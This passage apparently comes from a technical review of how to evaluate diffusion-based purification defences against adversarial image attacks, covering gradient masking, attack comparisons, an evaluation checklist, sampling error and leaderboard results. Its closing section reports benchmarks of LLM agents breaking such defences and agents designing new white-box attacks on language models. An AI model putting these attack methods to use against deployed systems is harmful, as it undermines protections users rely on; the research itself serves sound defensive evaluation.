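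At each step, their attack estimates the probability $q_i$ that path $i$ belongs to the vulnerable group, by predicting which paths one shared perturbation could fool. It then weights the gradients accordingly:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\nabla_x L_i.$$

To save time, it combines the gradients at the classifier's input and passes the result back through only one representative path. This shortcut assumes that the paths have similar Jacobians.

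As evidence that the paths conflict, Wang and colleagues report that when they purified each attacked image ten times with DiffPure, 46.3% of the images received a wrong label in some runs and the correct one in others. But such mixed results would also occur if all the paths shared one weakness and the image lay close to the decision boundary, so they don't establish a conflict.

Kassis and colleagues reply that the paths don't belong to fixed groups, because an attacker with correct gradients can steer the diffusion model itself towards misleading pictures. They support this with a theorem that describes the attack as optimising the model's parameters, but an attack changes only the network's inputs. The proof shows that averaging gradients over draws gives the gradient of the expected error. This is the usual justification for EOT and holds for any sufficiently smooth random defence. The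 proof doesn't show that following this gradient leads to a good adversarial example, which is what Wang and colleagues dispute.

The experiments in *DiffBreak* are more informative. They compare DiffHammer with an ordinary attack, using exact gradients for both.

| Purifier | Scoring | Ordinary attack | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Worst-of-10 | 17.19% | 10.16% |
| DiffPure | Majority vote | 39.45% | 38.28% |
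| GDMP | Worst-of-10 | 7.03% | 7.81% |
| GDMP | Majority vote | 16.8% | 25.39% |

Kassis and colleagues dismiss the worst-of-10 differences as random variation and conclude that DiffHammer has no advantage. But on DiffPure the difference is 18 images, more than the 11 they accept as proof that exact gradients beat the surrogate. An attack that concentrates on some paths should do better when one error is enough and worse when it needs errors in a majority of runs. The DiffPure results partly fit this pattern. On GDMP, DiffHammer gained nothing under worst-of-10 scoring and did much worse against voting, so selecting paths is not a general improvement.

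Yuezhang and Wei separated the effect of randomness from that of the purifier's geometry. They first found that purification moves an attacked image further from the original, contrary to the common explanation that it moves the image back. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ distance from the clean image grew from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards.

Most of that movement comes from the purifier's noise. With the random numbers fixed, images at a typical distance of 1.00 from the original were only 0.24 from their common centre after purification. The purifier therefore compresses the neighbourhood of an image, but moves it to a different place on each run. Adding more noise before denoising increased both the compression and accuracy against an attacker who knew the random numbers.

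| Noising steps | Share of a small change that remains | Accuracy when the attacker knows the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

Deterministic denoising compressed less and gave lower accuracy, on roughly the same curve of accuracy against compression. According to the analysis, the compression mainly affects changes that make a picture look unnatural and largely preserves changes from one natural picture to another. This would explain how compression can weaken an attack without erasing the differences between classes.

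The rest of the measured robustness depends on the randomness. With 100 noising steps, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with one draw per step, 59.3% under EOT, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the draw. Yuezhang and Wei explain the gap with a geometric model in which each draw has a worst direction, and a perturbation succeeds if it goes far enough in that direction. Perturbations computed for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, so an attack on one draw rarely goes far in the worst direction for another. Their measurements fit the model for correlations up to about 0.2, but they have no measurements between about 0.2 and 1.

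Part of this gap may be real protection rather than gradient masking. Another part came from a weak attack, since the EOT attacks of Lee and Kim and of Li and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to about 46%. The finding that worst directions differ between draws supports part of the DiffHammer account, but it doesn't show that the paths fall into two groups.

### A low-frequency attack under a different limit

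Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that reduces DiffPure and GDMP to almost zero even under majority voting. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, and the purifier's noise easily hides such changes. The new attack passes the image through a chain of learned filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, so the changes are smooth and spread over larger areas. It minimises

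$$\ell(x') + c\,\max\big(d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x, x') - 0.05,\; 0\big),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the defended classifier is wrong, $c$ is a weight, and $d_{\text{LPIPS}}$ is a perceptual distance that compares two pictures through the features of a neural network.

On CIFAR-10, with 128 votes, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% with the small classifier and 3.13% with the large one. It reduced GDMP's accuracy to 0.00% and 0.39%, respectively. On ImageNet, with eight votes, no combination of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.39% accuracy. DiffPure's accuracy was still only 0.78% with an adversarially trained classifier.

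These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the attack doesn't limit each pixel's change to 8/255. They show that DiffPure fails under this perceptual limit, but they don't lower the upper bound on its robustness at $\epsilon = 8/255$. They matter to anyone who deploys a purifier against real attackers, who can choose smooth changes if those work better. Their relevance depends on whether people fail to notice changes within the perceptual limit. Kassis and colleagues support the claim that people don't notice them with example images and thresholds from earlier work.

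### Newer purifiers and their evaluations

Some purifiers use a diffusion model without running its denoising process. They adjust the image by gradient descent until the model can accurately predict noise added to it, which is a sign that the image resembles the training data:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\xi}\left\|\xi - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_k + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\xi,\; t\right)\right\|^2.$$

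Each step contains a gradient, so an attack needs second derivatives here too. If the software discards them, the derivative of every step becomes the identity, and an attack meant to be exact becomes BPDA without warning. Wang and colleagues tested a purifier of this kind at $\epsilon = 4/255$ and measured an average accuracy of 69.57% under BPDA but 40.55% under PGD. Li and colleagues attacked another at 8/255 and reduced its accuracy to 13.28%.

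Li and colleagues also proposed their own defence, ADBM, which fine-tunes the diffusion model on noisy adversarial images so that it learns to turn them back into clean ones. In their main test at 8/255, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy and DiffPure 42.2%, each with an uncertainty of about two points. The evaluation avoids most of the known faults. Both purifiers use five deterministic denoising steps and no guidance, so the exact gradient takes little compute and has no hidden path. In a test on standard DiffPure, doubling the number of draws from 20 to 40 changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, and doubling the number of attack steps didn't lower it.

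Their black-box results are much weaker evidence. On a dataset of house numbers, Square Attack and SPSA left ADBM within 0.2 points of its clean accuracy. Li and colleagues present this as a practical advantage over adversarial training, but the purifier's randomness hampers both attacks. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues found 83.37% accuracy for DiffPure under SPSA, compared with 46.88% under their white-box attack.

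Lee and Kim's own defence purifies an image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, for a total of 470 denoising steps. It kept 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the small classifier. The attack used surrogate gradients, so an exact gradient might lower the score.

Known faults still affect evaluations of defences published in 2026. The evaluations of *PurSAMERE* and the diffusion defence for audio deepfake detectors both replace the purifier with the identity in the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, BPDA overstated DiffPure's accuracy by at least 34 points and GDMP's by at least 51, compared with Lee and Kim's surrogate attack. The two new defences may not be as weak as DiffPure and GDMP, but their scores need confirmation from an attack that differentiates the purifier itself.

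*TARO* provides better evidence on one point, because restoring a detached part of the gradient barely changed its score. This result doesn't rule out errors from too few draws, a mismatch between the forward and backward passes, or another missing gradient path.

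## Deciding whether the remaining robustness is real and reporting it

Published scores for DiffPure differ widely, partly because evaluators stopped improving their attacks at different points. Choosing the order of work and the stopping rules before seeing any results makes it harder to stop at a convenient score.

### An order of work

The steps below combine the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with the tests from earlier sections. Meeting a stopping rule means only that the next step is worth starting. The threshold for "almost no images" should be set in advance, and one in 100 is a reasonable choice.

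| Step | Work | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Write down the attacker's goal, knowledge, budget and number of attempts, and the accuracy claimed | Someone else could name an experiment that would refute the claim |
| Code | Run the complete defence on unaltered images | Clean accuracy matches the published figure |
| Baseline | Remove the defence component and attack the rest | Accuracy is near zero, or matches the published score if the model had adversarial training |
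| Gradient | Test the gradient stage by stage and repair it where it fails | A full-sized step along the gradient raises the loss on nearly every image |
| Main attack | Run PGD through the whole defence with at least two losses | Doubling the steps, restarts and random draws breaks almost no further images |
| Cross-checks | Run gradient-free, label-only and transferred attacks | They break almost no images that the main attack missed |
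| Planted example | Run the attack on a modified network that is certainly vulnerable | The attack succeeds at least 95% of the time and random search does much worse |
| Final adaptive attack | Freeze the defence and attack each feature that might explain its score | Every such feature has had its own attack |

If the main attack, the cross-checks or the planted example reveals a problem, the evaluator checks the gradient again. The rule for the main attack is not enough on its own, because a zero gradient would also satisfy it.

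Athalye and colleagues' example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full access. For a randomised defence, the claim also has to state whether predictions are combined by voting and how many attempts the attacker gets. An attack that tests the claim must stay within these limits. Carlini and colleagues regard a successful attack under a different limit as useful research, but not as a refutation.

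They also warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, and against running several nearly identical attacks. Default attack settings are also risky because other researchers tuned them on older defences.

For defences without randomness, Lucas and colleagues offer another cross-check. They take a random slice of one to six dimensions through the image and search it with both a regular grid and PGD. The grid misses little in such a small space, so PGD should find nearly everything the grid finds. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found adversarial examples for 92% of the images that any method had broken, and the grid for 98%. On k-winners-take-all, the figures were 63% and 95%, and 20 restarts raised PGD only to 91%. The test compares search methods and doesn't estimate robustness, since even a six-dimensional slice is a tiny part of the 3,072-dimensional space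 available to an attacker.

There is no natural point at which to stop improving the final attack. Carlini and colleagues advise asking why a defence might stop existing attacks and designing a new attack around the answer. For a diffusion purifier, this means using more random draws, an exact gradient and every path from the input to the output. Athalye and colleagues compare this step to measuring a model on its test data. If the designers change the defence afterwards, evaluators have to start the attack again with knowledge of the new version.

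The checklist's own authors say that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of it, and that some of the strongest known defences don't.

### The same model without the defence

A defended model's high score may come entirely from the underlying network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, includes several networks both with and without an added component. One such component, MeanSparse, suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their averages. Another is SODEF, the neural ODE described earlier. The last column gives the lowest recorded accuracy, which comes from APGD with BPDA for MeanSparse, and from AutoAttack combined with examples transferred from the base network for SODEF.

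| Component and base network | Base network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

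Every component appeared to add one to five points under AutoAttack, but under the stronger attack each defended network scored slightly below its own base. An evaluator who saw only the 73.10% would have thought MeanSparse was an excellent defence, when nearly all of that robustness came from adversarial training.

The comparison should use the same weights, images and budget, and include running time. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) found that SODEF and Anti-Adversaries slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. That paper promotes a rival method, but its result agrees with the evaluation by Croce and colleagues. A defender willing to accept the eightfold running time of Anti-Adversaries could instead run a larger adversarially trained network.

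### Combining attacks image by image

An attacker with several attacks can try all of them on each image and keep whichever result works. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The score against this attacker is the left side of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} f(a(x)) \;\le\; \min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} f(a(x)).$$

The right side is the score under whichever single attack is strongest on average.

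Here is an invented example with 100 images. Attack A leaves 60% accuracy and attack B leaves 55%.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| A fails | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Only 38 of the 100 images survive both attacks, so robust accuracy is 38%. Reporting the stronger attack alone would give 55%, and averaging the two scores would give 57.5%, which doesn't match any sensible attacker. The combined score can't be calculated from the separate ones. If 60% of images survive attack A and 55% survive attack B, the share that survive both could be anywhere from 15%, if the attacks never succeed on the same image, to 55%, if B breaks every image that A does.

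The image-by-image table can also reveal gradient masking that the averages hide. Suppose B is PGD and A is a gradient-free attack. PGD is stronger on average, as it should be, so comparing the averages gives no sign of masking. But A broke 17 images on which PGD failed, and Carlini and colleagues say there should be very few such images.

With a random defence, scoring the chosen images on fresh draws matters even more here, because each extra attack adds another opportunity for an error by chance.

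### Sampling error

Slow defences force evaluators to use few images. If a fraction $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images survives, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 17% robust accuracy on 256 images, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.17 \times 0.83/256} \approx 0.046$, or 4.6 points. Robust accuracy under the same attack on the whole test set would probably be between 12.4% and 21.6%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 5,400 images.

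The margin covers only the choice of images and not the weakness of the attack, so the interval limits true robustness only from above.

The formula also fails when the measured robust accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If none of 256 images survives the attack, it gives a margin of zero, although that result would be unsurprising even if up to about 1.2% of all images were robust.

When two models are tested on the same images, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by counting the images on which they disagree. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the base network gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the defended one gets right. The difference is $b - c$ images, with a margin of error of roughly $1.96\sqrt{b+c}$. For example, Croce and colleagues measured 53.9% for a base network and 52.2% with SODEF on 1,000 images, a difference of 17 images. If $b = 20$ and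 $c = 3$, the margin is about 9 images and the defence probably does harm. If $b = 100$ and $c = 83$, the margin is about 27 and the difference could easily be chance. Both cases give the same two percentages, so evaluators should publish the result for every image.

A complete result might read as follows, with invented numbers: "We attacked 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and full access to the model. The network classified 412 of them correctly under all five attacks (41.2%, margin of error 3.1 points). Without the purifier, it classified 405 correctly under the same attacks." The attack settings, code, trained model and adversarial images should accompany the result.

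### The standard set by adversarial training

A defence can improve on its own base network and still be worse than an available alternative. In April 2026, the strongest CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 adversarially trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same list. Progress has since slowed or moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (2026), a July study of how much robustness reduces clean accuracy, counts 98 robust models in this category, none published after 2024.

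A fair comparison uses networks of similar size, because size affects robustness. A WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% robust accuracy. DiffPure with a classifier of the same architecture had 46.84% robust accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack. The training data differ, but the 21-point gap is hard to attribute to that alone.

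These leaderboard scores are more trustworthy than most because Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients, randomised models and models that optimise during inference. These exclusions correspond closely to shattered gradients, stochastic gradients and the long loops that make gradients vanish or explode. The leaderboard still contains some awkward cases, such as k-winners-take-all, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when evaluators added 30 restarts of Square Attack.

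AutoAttack remains the usual standard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) described it that way in September. But it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, even for adversarially trained networks. Talluri cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also cites work from 2025 showing that TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. Adversarial training therefore doesn't exempt a model from the tests above.

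A proof can show how much of a robustness score is real. One network on the list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, a range of 0.4 points. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

Robustness of 100% is not a realistic target either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a scaling study in which CIFAR-10 robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. Athalye and colleagues also caution that a model trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes may have little protection against other kinds.

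### The dispute over attack cost and secrecy

Athalye and colleagues say that hiding the gradient adds no robustness if it only delays an attacker. They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a cap below several thousand attack steps. They count two defences as equally robust if both fail equally often in the end, even if one takes a second to attack and the other takes ten.

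Defenders of deployed systems can reply that real attackers face limits. A company may cap queries, block suspicious accounts or keep part of its system secret. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) adds randomness during both training and use to make it harder for spammers and intruders to adapt. In experiments on spam filtering and intrusion detection, this made random forests, which combine many decision trees, more robust.

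The evidence on query limits partly supports the defenders. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated attackers probing a randomised classifier. The random answers misled an attacker who trusted each one. When the attacker repeated every probe and discarded inputs with inconsistent answers, the attack's success rate rose by 16.7%. Repeating probes uses up queries, so a strict cap would still help the defender. Lucas and colleagues, who oppose randomised defences, also accept that randomness hinders attacks that depend on queries.

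A query cap does not stop adversarial examples computed on a substitute model. A designer who relies on one should therefore report how the attack success rate grows with the number of queries, and how often transferred examples succeed without any queries.

To test how much a defence relies on secrecy, evaluators instead reveal the secret and measure how far accuracy falls. Lucas and colleagues did this by fixing the noise in three random defences. For an energy-based purifier, accuracy under attack hardly changed. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but it was 83% when the defence alternated between two patterns and 88% with three. They concluded that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising.

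The DiffPure experiment doesn't support much of a conclusion in either direction. DiffPure classifies only about 90% of clean images correctly, so an attack that leaves accuracy at 88% has barely worked, and later attacks reduced it to about 46%. The result with three noise patterns is also suspicious. An attacker can average exactly over three known patterns, so there is little reason for them to protect as well as unlimited fresh noise, and the attack probably failed to average over them. Testing a fixed-noise version alongside the random one is still good advice because it removes one obstacle to the evaluation.

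Anyone who argues that a defence is robust because attacking it takes too much computation should also count the defender's computation. Suppose an attack takes 200 steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 gradients, and each gradient takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the defence. One adversarial image then takes as much computation as classifying 12,000 images. For a service that classifies a million images a day, that is 1.2% of one day's computation. Making the defence ten times slower multiplies both the attacker's and the defender's computation by ten and leaves the ratio unchanged, but the defender does the extra computation on every image, while the attacker does it only for the images they choose to attack.

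Encryption also works by making attacks slow, but it can slow them far more than masked gradients usually do. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of trying every key and barely increases the user's work, so 128 bits can make that search infeasible. Repairing a masked gradient usually multiplies the attacker's work by a modest factor, such as about two for checkpointing or 20 for averaging over 20 draws. No obfuscated-gradient defence described here comes with a proof that attacking it is as hard as breaking a cipher.

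The NP-hardness of finding the worst perturbation doesn't provide such a proof either. It means that, if P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some networks and inputs, but these need not include a trained classifier and a typical photograph. PGD routinely finds adversarial examples for undefended networks despite this hardness.

Defenders can use real computational hardness in other ways. For example, a system could accept only photographs with a valid digital signature from a trusted camera, so an attacker who altered a signed photograph would have to forge a new signature. This protection doesn't depend on the classifier's gradient, but it doesn't stop someone from altering the scene in front of the lens.

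A defence that only makes attacks more demanding, without preventing them, may still be worth deploying. Its designers should then state this limit in the threat model and report the queries or computing time needed per successful attack. Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack does not provide this information.

### Whether AI agents can do this work

Breaking a defence takes expert time, but checking the result is easy, so the task is well suited to automation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents built on large language models can break defences. The researchers started with 612,495 papers and used a simple classifier to select about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning. A language model reduced these to 1,652 possible defences, from which the researchers picked 211 diverse ones with public code. They could not get most of that code to run,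 even after a few hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 cleaner ones from a self-study course.

In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), an agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a fixed budget. It breaks the defence if the model's accuracy on the altered images falls below half its accuracy on the clean ones. The July 2025 conference version of the paper reports stronger results than the March version.

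| Agent | Date of results | Course defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

The rise from 21% to 37% on real code compares one agent with several. For single agents, the rise was from 21% to 30%, or about four more defences out of 51. The scoring rule also makes 100% an unreasonable goal, because even a perfect attack would not count as breaking a network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% true robust accuracy.

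In March 2025, obfuscated gradients were among the main obstacles for AI agents trying to break defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, carried out a successful one-step attack on 13 and broke 11 with PGD. In one case an agent replaced a missing derivative with code that returned the sum of the input pixels. When PGD failed because the gradient pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1.

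These figures are well over a year old and almost certainly understate what current agents can do. In March 2026, the project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That same month, *Claudini* (2026) reported that agents had designed new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents improved their methods without human help, using a library of earlier attacks, a fixed computing budget and a script that scored each attempt. An evaluator of an image defence can provide all three, so it makes sense to include a current agent in the final adaptive attack. Any adversarial image the agent finds counts if the complete defence misclassifies it, but an agent's failure is no better evidence of robustness than any other failed attack.
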